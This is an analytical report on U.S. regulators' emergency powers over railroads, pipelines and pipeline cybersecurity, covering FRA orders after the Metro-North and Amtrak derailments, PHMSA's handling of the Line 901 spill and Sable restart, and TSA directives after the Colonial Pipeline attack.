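Amtrak had programmed its automatic train control to enforce the limit at this curve for southbound trains but not northbound ones, and this train was northbound. The limit dropped from 80 mph on the approach to 50 mph at the curve. If FRA had given Amtrak the order it gave Metro-North in December 2013, the curve would have been on Amtrak's list within days.

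The repair was also quick. FRA told Amtrak on the Saturday after the accident to reprogram the signals there, and Amtrak did so before service resumed on Monday, according to an FRA press release republished by SMART Union (2015). We can't be certain that an earlier order would have prevented the derailment, because Metro-North could propose its own dates for the signal work. But it would have put a second person in the cab until Amtrak finished that work.

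On May 21, FRA issued Emergency Order No. 31, which made its weekend instructions legally binding. Amtrak had five days to list similar curves on the Northeast Corridor, its main line between Washington and Boston, and 20 days to submit a plan. It also had to begin installing more speed limit signs within 30 days. FRA exempted stretches already using positive train control, a newer system that enforces speed limits automatically and that Congress had told railroads to install by the end of 2015. If reprogramming the old signals would delay the new system, Amtrak could propose an alternative, such as radio calls between the engineer and a second employee able to apply the brakes.

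The Federal Railroad Administration's *Emergency Order Under 49 U.S.C. 20104 Establishing Requirements* (2015) did not criticize Amtrak's general record, and called the company "diligent" in installing positive train control. The agency seems to have singled out Amtrak only because Amtrak had the accident. The order also affected other passenger railroads that it did not name. They run trains on the corridor and were subject to the new speed enforcement at the listed curves, so the agency let them apply for special approval too. An order to one firm can therefore bind others in practice if they depend on something that firm controls.

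This time FRA gave the rest of the industry much more specific advice. On June 9 it issued Safety Advisory 2015-03, which recommended that all passenger railroads do roughly what it had ordered Amtrak to do. The U.S. Department of Transportation called this a "smart and targeted approach".

| Measure | Metro-North | Amtrak's Northeast Corridor | Other passenger railroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| List places where the limit falls by more than 20 mph | Ordered December 2013, 4 days allowed | Ordered May 2015, 5 days allowed | Advised June 2015; required by Congress December 2015, 90 days allowed |
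| Make signals enforce the limit | Ordered December 2013 | Ordered May 2015, with alternatives | Advised June 2015; Congress then required a plan to enforce the limits |
| Second employee in the cab or in contact with the engineer | Ordered December 2013 | Permitted as an alternative | Advised June 2015 where signals could not enforce the limit |
| More speed limit signs | Not in the order | Ordered May 2015 | Advised June 2015 |

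### Whether other railroads should have been included

FRA had some reasons for caution in 2013. A second employee on every passenger train would have been expensive, some railroads had no automatic train control to reprogram, and signal engineers were busy with positive train control. But these reasons did not apply to requiring each railroad to list its sharp speed reductions. A railroad could have compiled the list largely from documents it already had, and FRA would have learned from the lists how many curves lacked protection.

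FRA could also act without a bad record at each company. In August 2013 it issued an order to railroads across the country because of an accident in Quebec, and in April 2015 it issued Emergency Order No. 30 to every railroad with certain oil trains. FRA knew that some railroads had already programmed their signals to enforce speed limits at curves, but it could have exempted them automatically, as it had exempted railroads with protected switches in 2005. It probably should have included the other railroads in the first order, at least for the list.

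The decision to issue advice instead of an order in June 2015 is easier to defend. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Industry Response to Safety Advisories FRA-2013-08 and FRA-2015-03* (2016) concluded that "virtually all" passenger railroads had responded well. Capital Metro in Austin, Texas, whose trains have a single operator, was the main exception to the advice on second employees. Several railroads rejected extra signs as unnecessary or too expensive. The agency based these findings partly on what the railroads had told it, so they are weaker evidence than an inspection of every curve. Still, they suggest that detailed advice after two fatal accidents achieved most of what an order would have.

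Congress still made the central steps compulsory. The Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act, signed on December 4, 2015, gave every intercity and commuter passenger railroad 90 days to survey its track, including curves, bridges and tunnels, and another 120 days to submit a plan for FRA's approval. Other railroads were therefore legally required to make the list about two years after Metro-North was.

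### Cracked container cars in 1972

When a product is dangerous, an order to one owner may leave the same product in use elsewhere. FRA's first emergency order dealt with this problem in Flexi-Van cars, railcars that carried containers on a single long central beam called the center sill. The cars came in five designs, Mark I to Mark V. If a car's center sill broke completely, it could cause a very serious accident.

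Nearly all of these cars ran on the Penn Central, a large railroad in the Northeast and Midwest, which used about 400 of them for high-speed mail. On August 30, 1972, inspectors examined 58 of its Mark III and Mark IV cars and found cracked center sills in 32. Sixteen of those 32 were in trains at the time. On September 7, inspectors found cracks in 17 of 27 cars. FRA warned the company, but it did not fix the problem.

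Although all this evidence came from one railroad, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Emergency Order and Notice Pertaining to Flexi-Van Cars* barred every railroad from using Mark III and IV cars starting September 27. An owner could return a car to service if an inspection found no crack, but then had to inspect it again wherever it was loaded or unloaded, and at least every 48 hours. Cracked cars had to stay out of service until the railroad repaired them by an FRA-approved method.

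FRA did not know whether Marks I, II and V had the same weakness. It asked their owners to inspect them and report by October 4, began its own investigation, and mentioned that it could issue subpoenas. It would then decide whether those designs needed an order too.

FRA counted 1,557 Flexi-Van cars, about 1,000 of them Mark III or IV. Only 25 of those were in the fleet of another railroad, the Milwaukee Road, so extending the order beyond Penn Central affected few additional cars. The Santa Fe railroad had only Mark V cars and received only the request for information. FRA dealt with the uncertainty sensibly by banning the designs it had evidence against and setting a short deadline for finding out about the rest.

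### Tank cars from two related designs

In May 2014 a two-year-old tank car built by American Railcar Industries leaked ethanol in a rail yard at Franklin Park, Illinois. A laboratory found pockets of slag, a waste product of welding, in the welds around an outlet at the bottom of the car. Some of the pockets went almost all the way through the welds. The car's owner, the finance company CIT, then inspected 386 similar cars and found the same kind of defect in about 15 percent of them.

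American Railcar and another manufacturer, ACF Industries, had built about 14,800 cars with this weld design between 2009 and 2015. About 20 companies owned them. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railworthiness Directive for Certain Railroad Tank Cars* (2017), the agency had also traced similar defects to six other welders, so it could not attribute the problem to one careless employee.

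FRA issued a directive to the owners on September 30, 2016, more than two years after the leak. It relied on a hazardous-materials regulation rather than either emergency power. The regulation lets FRA order early inspections when it has an "objectively reasonable and articulable belief" that a design may be unsafe. This test is easier to meet than an imminent hazard, which would have been hard to claim after such a long wait. But the regulation authorizes inspections and tests, and FRA did not ban the cars.

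The original directive required owners to inspect all the cars. American Railcar replied that the country's roughly 70 tank-car shops would need until the end of 2021 to do so. ACF argued that its cars, about a tenth of the total, should not be included, because the leaking car was American Railcar's and nobody had shown that ACF's had the same defects.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) replaced the directive on November 18, seven weeks after issuing it. FRA's *Railworthiness Directive (RWD) No. 2016-01* (2016) now gave each owner 12 months to test only the highest-mileage 15 percent of its cars in hazardous-materials service. FRA would use the results to decide about the others. It also set up a separate sample of ACF's cars and offered to exempt them if they proved sound. It still required a test procedure that could find 90 percent of defects of a given size.

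American Railcar Industries (2016) asked FRA to withdraw this version too. It wrote that the leak had been about one gallon and that inspections of some 900 cars had found no leaks or cracks. Its engineering analysis indicated that even if the weld defects were cracks, they would not grow. The company put the chance of another small leak from such a weld at no more than 1 in 10,000. It also argued that FRA could order existing tests earlier than usual but could not create a 90 percent standard without notice-and-comment rulemaking. It pointed out that the car that leaked would not have been among the 15 percent with the highest mileage.

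The last point is a good one because welders left the slag there when they built the cars. High mileage could therefore help reveal whether the defects grew into cracks, but not which cars had defects. The 1 in 10,000 probability is less reassuring if it applies to each car, because we would then expect one or two more leaks among 14,800 cars, which FRA noted could carry toxic or highly flammable liquids. However, FRA did not really answer the company's analysis of whether the defects would grow, the most important technical question in the dispute.

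Later inspections supported FRA's view of how common the defects were. By July 2017, owners had tested 339 American Railcar cars by the new procedure, and 20.65 percent had welds that failed the standard. Of 60 ACF cars, 23.33 percent failed, which refuted ACF's argument for an exemption. Owners also retested 76 cars that had already been inspected and, in some cases, repaired, and 17.11 percent failed. The earlier voluntary inspections had apparently missed some defects, or the repairs had not removed them. But a weld that fails the standard may never leak, so these results did not show how dangerous the cars were.

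The company sued in the D.C. Circuit, and in March 2017 it asked the court to rescind the directive (Moussako, 2017, *Icahn's Railcar Co. Asks DC Circ. To Rethink Tank Weld Rule*). The two sides settled in August. American Railcar agreed to do most of the testing by the end of 2017 (OK Energy Today, 2017), about six weeks after the deadline in the revised directive. The court dismissed the case, so it never decided whether FRA could set a new testing standard this way.

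In October 2016, two weeks after the first tank-car directive, the Department of Transportation used its emergency hazardous-materials power to ban Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone from all flights to, from or within the United States, whether in a pocket, in luggage or as cargo. Samsung had recalled the phone because batteries were overheating, but some of the replacements overheated too. Like the tank-car directive, the ban applied to people who had the product, not to its manufacturer. It took effect within a day, which was reasonable because a passenger could leave a phone at home more easily than a company could replace a fleet of tank cars it depended on.

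### Advice after East Palestine

A Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, on February 3, 2023, after a wheel bearing overheated. Thirty-eight cars left the track, including 11 tank cars of hazardous materials, and officials later burned off the vinyl chloride from five of them. Nobody died in the derailment, but residents had to evacuate.

Railroads use trackside detectors to find hot bearings. No federal rule specified how far apart freight railroads should place them or at what temperature a crew should stop the train. NTSB investigators found that successive detectors had measured the bearing at 38°F, 103°F and 253°F above the air temperature. Only the last reading triggered an alarm for the crew to stop, which came too late.

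FRA responded with Safety Advisory 2023-01, which recommended that railroads review their temperature limits and consider tracking how a bearing's temperature changes from one detector to the next. Two more advisories that spring dealt with very long trains and how railroads arrange the cars in a train. FRA also assessed Norfolk Southern's safety, much as it had Metro-North's, but did not issue an emergency order.

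The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had chosen advice over an order before. In February 2018 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended an emergency order requiring trains to approach certain switches slowly while signals were out of service, but the FRA published a draft safety advisory instead.

The legal case for an order after East Palestine looks at least as strong as the case for the 2013 order on parked trains, when FRA already had a rule on securement. The difficulty was probably deciding what to require. In March 2023 the largest railroads agreed to stop trains when a bearing was 170°F hotter than the air, but the second reading at East Palestine was only 103°F, so that limit would not have stopped the train sooner. They also promised to space detectors about 15 miles apart on average. The last two detectors the train passed were about 19 miles apart, so closer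 spacing might have helped, but installing detectors takes time. FRA could more easily have ordered railroads to act on a rapid rise between two readings, which some railroads could already monitor.

Two rules became binding in 2024, but neither dealt with hot bearings. FRA required at least two crew members on most trains, though the East Palestine train already had three people aboard. PHMSA required railroads to give emergency responders accurate electronic information about the hazardous materials on a train, a measure Congress had called for in 2015. A Senate bill introduced after the derailment would have required rules on detectors, but it had not passed when that Congress ended.

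## Pipelines: from orders to one operator to a power over all operators

Until 2016, PHMSA could shut one company's pipeline before holding a hearing, but it could not give the same order to several companies at once. FRA could always do so, because the railroad statute covers an unsafe condition or practice wherever it occurs. Congress then gave PHMSA this power too, but attached more conditions to it than to either of the older emergency powers.

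### Orders to one operator

A corrective action order requires one pipeline operator to fix or shut a hazardous facility. Under 49 U.S.C. 60112, PHMSA must first find that the facility is or would be hazardous to life, property or the environment. It has to consider, where relevant, the pipe's age, manufacturer and resistance to corrosion, what the pipe carries and at what pressure, the soil, climate and population along the route, and any recommendations from the NTSB. It can then order the operator to stop or restrict use of the line, or to inspect, test, repair or replace parts of it.

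Normally the operator gets notice and a chance for a hearing first. PHMSA can skip both if it finds that waiting would make serious harm likely, but it must then offer a hearing and a fast review as soon as practicable. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2019), the final rule on the newer power, describes the facts in corrective action orders as "preliminary findings" that may change as an investigation continues. For risks that an operator can deal with over a longer period, PHMSA can issue a notice of proposed safety order, also to a single operator.

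### The rupture of Line 901

On May 19, 2015, Line 901, a crude oil pipeline operated by Plains Pipeline, ruptured near Refugio State Beach in Santa Barbara County, California. It spilled more than 100,000 gallons, according to *An update on Sable Offshore developments* (Bendell, 2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that oil had flowed easily to the ocean through a culvert that was built after the pipeline and that Plains had not adequately considered in its spill plan. A control room operator had also inhibited an alarm that could have helped staff recognize the rupture.

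PHMSA's corrective action order is dated May 21, two days after the spill. It required Plains to suspend operations on Line 901, remove the remaining oil and make safety improvements, according to PHMSA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Issues Corrective Action Order to Plains Pipeline, LP* (2015). FRA had taken five days to issue its order to Metro-North and 27 days to issue Emergency Order No. 28. PHMSA's decision was easier because it could tell that a burst pipe should not carry oil without knowing why it had burst.

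It took much longer to work out what would make the line safe to restart, and PHMSA amended the order to require more of Plains as the investigation progressed. PHMSA traced the rupture to a lack of corrosion protection. Operators usually run a small electric current through buried steel pipe to slow corrosion, a method called cathodic protection. But the builders had wrapped this pipe in foam insulation and plastic tape, which can block the current.

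The longer line that carried the oil inland had the same insulation. PHMSA later required a restart plan covering both lines, about 124 miles in all, with a long-term plan for managing corrosion under the insulation. A consent decree, which is a settlement enforced by a federal court, eventually took over the outstanding requirements of the order, which PHMSA had written in two days. The decree came from a case filed in 2020 and also applied to later owners.

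### A new owner restarts the line

Sable Offshore, a company created in 2020, took over the pipelines and the offshore platforms that supply them. The consent decree required a waiver from ordinary corrosion rules before anyone restarted the lines, and it allowed several ways to meet the order's requirement for a corrosion plan. One was a permit that left the insulation in place but required more frequent inspections, a combination of inspection tools, stricter repair standards and better analysis of how fast the corrosion was growing.

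California's Office of the State Fire Marshal, which regulated the lines at the time, granted waivers with conditions on December 17, 2024. It held no public process beforehand, according to a petition summarized by the Santa Barbara Superior Court. PHMSA did not object to the waivers. The trade magazine Offshore reported that by May 2025 Sable had restarted offshore production and completed the repairs the decree specified.

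Exactly a year after the state waivers, PHMSA took over jurisdiction, deciding that the lines belonged to an interstate system because they carry oil from the Outer Continental Shelf, the seabed under federal control. California objected that the lines lie entirely within the state. PHMSA approved Sable's restart plan within a week, as Bloomberg Law's *Sable Gets Federal Nod for Controversial California Pipeline* (2025) noted, and issued an "emergency special permit" on December 23.

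The permit lasted 60 days, and PHMSA waived public notice and comment because it considered this in the public interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Regulator Issues Emergency Permit for California Oil Pipe* (2025). The administration argued that President Trump's declaration of a national energy emergency had activated a waiver provision in the pipeline safety law (Bloomberg Law's *California's Sable Pipeline Suit Tests 'Energy Emergency' Reach*). PHMSA had also skipped the usual procedure in 2015, when it stopped the oil that this permit allowed to flow again.

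Environmental groups asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to block the permit, and it refused on December 31. The State of California (2026) then filed its own challenge, arguing that PHMSA had approved the restart before the repairs needed to address the missing corrosion protection were finished, and without applying the state's alternative conditions. California could be right even if Sable had repaired every defect on the decree's list, because repairing corroded spots does not restore the protection that the insulation blocks.

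Sable applied for a longer permit in January 2026. On March 13, while PHMSA was still taking public comments on the application, the Secretary of Energy used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies for national defense, to order Sable to restart the lines. PHMSA (2026) extended the comment period so that people could consider the new order. Oil was moving again that month, almost 11 years after the spill.

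PHMSA granted the longer permit on June 25, for ten years. The State of California's *Petition for Review* (2026) challenges the permit and attaches a copy. The permit exempts Sable from a rule that requires operators to repair certain corrosion along a pipe's lengthwise weld within 180 days. In return, Sable must clean the inside of the lines at least every two weeks, stay under set pressures and temperatures, and inspect the lines much more often than federal rules require. Before the restart, Sable also had to test the 11-mile section that includes the 2015 rupture by filling it with water and keeping it under pressure for at least 15 minutes. The pressure had to be at least one and a half times the maximum operating pressure, or the pressure that would bring the steel to its specified yield strength.

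These conditions are demanding, but PHMSA seems to have relied heavily on Sable for evidence that the company had met some of them. Sable had to finish certain repairs before restarting. In June, three months after the restart, PHMSA noted that Sable had "indicated" that these repairs were complete and told it to submit the records.

The State Fire Marshal raised a more technical objection, that its waivers had required Sable to allow for the error of inspection tools when deciding what to repair before the restart. If a tool can be wrong by ten percentage points, a spot where it reports that 35 percent of the pipe wall is gone might really have lost 45 percent. With a repair threshold of 40 percent, the operator would leave that spot unrepaired unless it allowed for the error. PHMSA replied that the waivers did not clearly state this requirement and that the extra margin was unnecessary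 for safety. The state's approach seems more sensible for a pipeline that depends on inspection because its corrosion protection may not work.

The consent decree still gave California a role, but on August 19 a federal judge agreed to change it (Farah, 2026, *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil*). The ruling ended state oversight but required Sable to report to the state twice a year, and the judge fined Sable $1.4 million for violating the decree (Velie, 2026, *Company can pump oil off Santa Barbara coast, judge rules*). In September, Sable asked Santa Barbara County for permission to dig up parts of the pipeline and check for anomalies (Green, 2026, *Sable Seeks Permission for Pipeline Excavation to Check for Anomalies*). That same month, conservation groups sued over the ten-year permit. A court had dismissed their case against the emergency permit as moot because the new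 permit had replaced it (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Lawsuit Challenges Second Trump Administration Permit for California Coastal Oil Pipeline*).

The 2015 order stopped the oil but gave PHMSA no lasting control over the restart. The restart came to depend on a court settlement, a dispute over which government regulated the line, and an energy official's use of a law that has little to do with pipeline safety.

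### The gap that Congress closed

Other companies also had insulated pipelines. On June 21, 2016, PHMSA published an advisory bulletin on corrosion under insulation, but companies did not have to follow it. The next day, President Obama signed the PIPES Act, which gave PHMSA the power to issue orders that all of them would have to follow.

PHMSA explained in *Pipeline Safety*, the interim rule it published that October, that it had lacked a way to act immediately on a danger affecting more than one operator. It could issue a binding corrective action order to only one operator at a time, and the bulletins it could send to all operators were only advice.

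PHMSA could still have sent each operator its own corrective action order, so the gap was a little narrower than this suggests. Suppose a mill had sold badly welded pipe to 12 operators. PHMSA could have written 12 orders, but for each one it would have needed to identify the operator's facility and find it hazardous. If it did not know who had bought the pipe, it could not have written the orders. Under the 2016 power, it can order every operator that has pipe from that mill to lower the pressure and report where the pipe is.

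The agency gave three examples of when it might use the power:

- A natural disaster affects many pipelines in one region.
- Someone discovers a serious flaw in pipe, in other equipment or in a supplier's materials.
- An accident reveals that an industry practice is unsafe and needs immediate or temporary correction.

FRA had already issued orders like the second and third, on container cars in 1972 and on parked trains in 2013. The disaster example differs because the operators may have done nothing wrong and have only their location in common. After a flood, PHMSA could order all operators with pipelines under certain rivers to inspect them before restarting, including those whose pipes turn out to be undamaged.

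### What PHMSA must find and consider

Congress enacted the power as 49 U.S.C. 60117(o), now cited as 60117(p), and PHMSA's procedures are in 49 CFR 190.236 and 190.237. The PHMSA administrator must first determine that an unsafe condition or practice, or a combination of them, is or is causing an imminent hazard, a term defined essentially as in hazardous-materials law. The administrator can then impose restrictions, prohibitions or safety measures on pipeline owners and operators without notice or a hearing. The term "safety measures" clearly covers positive duties such as inspections, whereas FRA has to fit such duties into the words "restrictions and prohibitions".

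Before issuing an order, the administrator must consider, as appropriate, how it would affect public health and safety, the national or regional economy, national security, and operators' ability to keep serving customers. The railroad and hazardous-materials powers contain no such list. Pipelines probably need one because customers often cannot switch to another supplier quickly. If PHMSA found faulty valves on gas lines serving a cold city in January, shutting the lines could leave people without heat. An order to reduce pressure and check the valves might be safer overall, even though it would leave some risk of a leak.

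The administrator must also consult federal agencies, state agencies and others who know about pipelines, "as the Administrator determines appropriate". The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America (INGAA), which represents companies that run long-distance gas pipelines, read this to mean that PHMSA must consult someone but could choose whom and how much. INGAA wanted PHMSA to consult the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission before issuing an order to any pipeline that the commission regulates. American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, the refiners' group, asked what kinds of experts PHMSA would consult.

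PHMSA refused to name whom it would consult or set a procedure for doing so, because it might have to act under very different circumstances. It agreed that it should generally consult before acting, but said urgency could affect when consultation was appropriate. This is reasonable for a danger that could kill someone tomorrow, but less convincing for slower problems like the weld flaws in tank cars, which FRA took more than two years to address. PHMSA could have promised to consult the energy commission whenever time allowed.

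The order must describe the hazard and state who is subject to the order, what they must do and how they can get relief. It must also explain how PHMSA considered the likely effects and tailored the order to the hazard, and why corrective action orders and safety orders would not be enough.

This last explanation is the closest thing in these transport laws to a test for industry-wide orders. FRA can choose between one railroad and all of them without giving a reason, as it did after the derailments at Spuyten Duyvil and Philadelphia, but PHMSA has to explain why it could not deal with the problem one operator at a time. That would probably be hard if only one company had a bad record, but it would be easy if many companies had bought the same flawed pipe.

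### What the industry asked PHMSA to change

PHMSA received eight comments on the interim rule, seven from companies or trade associations and one from an individual. Most were generally supportive. Several groups complained that PHMSA had made the rule without taking comments first, but Congress had given the agency only 60 days to issue temporary procedures, and it took 114. The final rule was due by March 19, 2017, but appeared on October 1, 2019, about two and a half years late.

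Four commenters wanted the rule to include the statute's limit that PHMSA may act "only to the extent necessary to abate the imminent hazard", and PHMSA added it. The statutory limit already applied, so the change mattered mainly to people who would read only the regulation. PHMSA said the change also made clear that an emergency order was no substitute for notice-and-comment rulemaking.

The American Gas Association objected to the word "administrative" in PHMSA's definition of an imminent hazard. PHMSA had written that the harm must be one that could happen before the end of a formal administrative proceeding, while Congress had written only "formal proceeding". PHMSA removed the word and said that a proceeding of any form would count. This may have slightly widened the power the association was trying to limit, because PHMSA can now look further ahead for possible harm if a court case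 would take longer than a proceeding within the agency.

Violations caused a more serious disagreement. INGAA, the gas association, argued that breaking a safety rule was not enough by itself to justify an emergency order, as did the American Petroleum Institute and the Association of Oil Pipe Lines in a joint comment. The oil groups also worried that PHMSA would declare companies guilty before hearing from them. PHMSA removed the word "violation" from the finding it must make, but kept it in the list of things an order may describe. An order can therefore report facts suggesting that operators broke a rule, but PHMSA must use its ordinary enforcement process to establish that they did and to penalize them.

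This compromise works well. Many dangerous practices also break rules, as improperly parking trains did in 2013, so PHMSA would lose much of the power if it could not mention such practices. An operator can also comply with an emergency order without admitting to anything.

The industry also won a change in how PHMSA delivers its orders. The interim rule relied on publication in the Federal Register and on PHMSA's website, which a small operator could miss. PHMSA must now also send each order by certified mail, courier or an electronic method that confirms receipt, to every operator it reasonably expects the order to affect. The agency said this would be practical because all pipeline operators file annual reports, which keep its list of operators current.

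### The hearing and the 30-day deadline

Any owner or operator that is subject to an order and harmed by it can petition for review. The petition must identify each part of the order that the operator wants PHMSA to change or end and include supporting evidence. Unlike the hazardous-materials rules, PHMSA's pipeline regulation has no deadline for filing.

Under the interim rule, PHMSA's associate administrator for pipeline safety could refuse a formal hearing if the petition identified no material facts in dispute. All the main trade groups opposed this. The refiners pointed out that soon after an accident, even the operator might not know what had happened and would need a hearing to find out. PHMSA accepted the argument and now sends every request for a formal hearing to an administrative law judge.

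The schedule is very tight. If an operator petitions on March 1 and asks for a hearing, the dates are as follows, leaving aside weekends:

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 4 | The associate administrator sends the case to the department's Office of Hearings |
| March 6 | PHMSA's lawyers may file a response |
| March 26 | The judge issues a report and recommendation |
| March 28 | The operator may ask the associate administrator to reconsider the report |
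| March 31 | The associate administrator decides |

INGAA and the two oil groups wanted the judge to finish by day 21 so that operators would have more time to respond. PHMSA could not agree, because Congress had required it to copy the 25-day deadline from the hazardous-materials procedures. Instead, it gave operators an extra day by giving up its own right to reply. Even so, an operator may have only two days to read the judge's report and respond.

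PHMSA also confirmed, at the oil groups' request, that it must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the order is valid, meaning that its case is more likely right than wrong. It has 30 days to do so, perhaps while investigators are still examining the accident.

The judge only recommends a decision. The associate administrator decides, and works for the administrator who issued the order, so the agency is still reviewing its own order. As with a hazardous-materials order, the order lapses 30 days after the petition unless there has been a decision or a written finding that the hazard continues.

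An industry-wide order could produce dozens of petitions. The associate administrator can combine those that raise common questions, even if only some of the operators want a formal hearing. The refiners wanted each operator to have a right to refuse to have its petition combined, but PHMSA thought separate hearings on the same facts would waste time. PHMSA also said the first petition in a combined case would start the 30 days. One operator can therefore set the deadline for an order that binds the whole industry. If PHMSA misses that deadline without making the written finding, the order ends for everyone.

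PHMSA can also release operators from an emergency order one at a time. The gas association and INGAA asked what would happen if one company fixed the problem faster than its competitors, and PHMSA confirmed that it could lift the order for that company and keep it for the rest. This gives each company a reason to hurry that it would not have if the order stayed in force for everyone until the slowest company had finished.

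### Going to court

An operator can sue once in federal district court, either after the associate administrator's decision or after a written finding that the hazard continues. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless someone with the authority to suspend it does so.

Chaparral Energy, an oil and gas company, wanted these cases to go straight to a federal appeals court, as most challenges to PHMSA's pipeline orders do. California, for example, took Sable's permits directly to the Ninth Circuit. PHMSA answered that Congress had specified the district courts and that the agency could not change that. Starting in district court adds a level of review, which could make a full challenge slower.

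| | Corrective action order | Pipeline emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be bound | One operator | Every operator with the same condition or practice |
| Required finding | The facility is or would be hazardous | An unsafe condition or practice is, or is causing, an imminent hazard |
| Action before a hearing | Only if delay would make serious harm likely | Allowed in every case |
| Hearing afterward | Informal | Formal if an operator asks |
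| First court | Court of appeals | District court |

PHMSA can issue both corrective action orders and emergency orders before a hearing, but only an operator under an emergency order can demand a formal hearing. Chaparral also asked for that right under corrective action orders. PHMSA said this was outside the scope of the rule, and suggested that Congress had granted the right for emergency orders because they could affect far more companies.

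That explains why Congress was cautious about industry-wide orders, but it does not justify weaker protection for a single company. A corrective action order can close a company's only pipeline for years while its competitors keep operating. An operator under an industry-wide order at least has trade associations to help it, and its competitors face the same costs.

### When an order lasts more than a year

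If nobody petitions, an order stays in force until PHMSA finds in writing that the hazard is over or a court ends the order. In 2019, PHMSA added another check that no commenter had asked for. Once an order has been in effect for more than 365 days, the administrator must assess whether the imminent hazard still exists. PHMSA must then either rescind the order, if the hazard is over, or start a rulemaking "as soon as practicable", which will eventually give the public a chance to comment on the requirements.

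Requiring PHMSA to start a rulemaking after a year is useful, but a similar requirement would not have done much to speed up the replacement of FRA's orders, because FRA was already working on permanent rules when Emergency Orders Nos. 24, 26 and 28 were a year old. PHMSA has no deadline for finishing its rule, and the emergency order can continue in the meantime. A deadline for publishing a proposed rule would put more pressure on the agency.

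### Whether PHMSA has used the power

In its 2019 final rule, PHMSA described only what it could or would do with the power and mentioned no order issued under the interim procedures it had published almost three years earlier. That suggests it had not used the power by then, but it may have done so since. Any order should be easy to find, because PHMSA must publish it in the Federal Register and on its website.

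The federal government used other powers in the two later cases where it intervened most visibly. PHMSA and the Department of Energy handled the restart of Sable's pipelines through permits and the Defense Production Act. After a cyberattack stopped the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration issued the binding orders to pipeline operators under a different law.

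## Security directives to pipeline operators after the Colonial Pipeline attack

On May 8, 2021, the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had stopped its pipelines because of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand money to unlock them. The shutdown temporarily disrupted supplies of gasoline and other fuels throughout the East Coast, according to *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), a notice from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Within 11 weeks, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a DHS agency, issued two binding directives to many pipeline operators at once.

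The directives were a sharp change for TSA. Congress had authorized the agency in 2007 to regulate pipeline security, but TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines, as the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines* noted.

### What TSA must decide before it acts

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gets its emergency power from 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2). If the TSA Administrator determines that the agency must issue a regulation or security directive "immediately in order to protect transportation security", the Administrator "shall" issue it without notice, public comment or prior approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security. This power overrides other laws and executive orders, including those that require a cost-benefit analysis.

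This trigger is much easier to meet than the one for PHMSA's power over unsafe practices, which requires PHMSA to find an imminent hazard. TSA only has to decide that the directive is urgent. It does not have to find anything wrong with an operator's pipes or computers, or say how likely an attack is. Some of this difference makes sense, because the danger of a cyberattack, unlike that of a bad weld, depends on what an attacker decides to do. But it means a general rise in hostility abroad can justify a directive to companies with good defenses.

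The Transportation Security Oversight Board provides the main check on a directive, after it has been issued. The board's members are the Secretaries of Homeland Security, Transportation, Defense and the Treasury, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence (or people they designate) and a representative of the National Security Council. Under 49 U.S.C. 115, the board has 30 days to ratify or disapprove a directive. A directive lapses after 90 days if the board has not acted on it.

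The board can tell TSA whether the rest of the government agrees with it, but it protects companies only weakly, because every member works for the executive branch and the chair, the Secretary of Homeland Security, oversees TSA. Section 114 also gives operators no right to the kind of formal hearing that railroads and pipeline operators can demand under the Department of Transportation's powers. Operators can ask TSA to change a directive or challenge it in a federal appeals court.

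### The first directive

TSA issued *Enhancing Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021) on May 27, 19 days after Colonial's announcement, and it took effect just after midnight. It applied only to operators that TSA had notified of their critical status, which TSA judged by factors such as how much they transported and whether they served other critical sectors. TSA (2026) later described them as the top 100 of more than 2,200 operators and estimated that they carried 85 percent of the country's hazardous liquids and natural gas. FRA's order on parked trains, by contrast, applied to every railroad on the national network.

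The directive had three main requirements:

- **A coordinator.** Each operator had seven days to name a cybersecurity coordinator and at least one alternate. The coordinator had to be a U.S. citizen eligible for a security clearance, whom the government could reach at any hour.
- **Incident reports.** Operators had to report cybersecurity incidents within 12 hours of identifying them to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another part of the department.
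- **A self-assessment.** Within 30 days, each operator had to compare its practices with TSA's voluntary guidelines, list the gaps, and say how and when it would close them.

The duty to report was very broad at first. Companies had 12 hours to report any unauthorized access, and TSA wrote that this might include an employee using a shared password on a system the employee was allowed to use. TSA revised the definition in December 2021 after hearing from the industry, and in May 2022 it extended the deadline to 24 hours.

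These requirements mostly gave the government information, including a list of each company's weaknesses, and did not require operators to change anything on their computers. They were undemanding enough to impose quickly. The self-assessment also made the guidelines a little less voluntary, because an operator that had ignored a recommendation now had to give TSA a date for fixing the problem.

### The second directive and what TSA kept secret

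The second directive, issued on July 19, 2021, went much further, requiring operators to adopt specific protections against attacks, write a response plan, and have an outside company review the design of their computer networks every year. People who had seen the directive told the trade publication CSO that it covered malware protection, separation of networks and multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. One provision required companies to change all their passwords, according to CSO's *TSA issues second cybersecurity directive for pipeline companies*.

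Nextgov's *TSA’s New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis* (2021) reported that the department had released the contents of the first directive but classed the second as "sensitive security information" and gave it only to people with a need to know. TSA lists an amended version of the second directive among its public directives under June 9, 2022, almost 11 months after the original.

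The case for secrecy was reasonable, because an attacker could use a list of required defenses and deadlines to learn which defenses companies may not have yet. But secrecy also kept independent engineers from pointing out mistakes. Section 114 forbids TSA to use the label to hide an administrative error or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can hardly check this while the document is secret. The later release suggests that much of the text could be public once operators had time to comply.

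### Office rules for pumps and valves

Pipeline companies use information technology for tasks such as email and billing, and operational technology to run pumps and valves. If a regulator requires a security update within a fixed number of days, an office worker can quickly restart a laptop to install it, but an operator may need to test the update on spare equipment and wait for a planned shutdown before restarting a computer that controls pipeline pressure.

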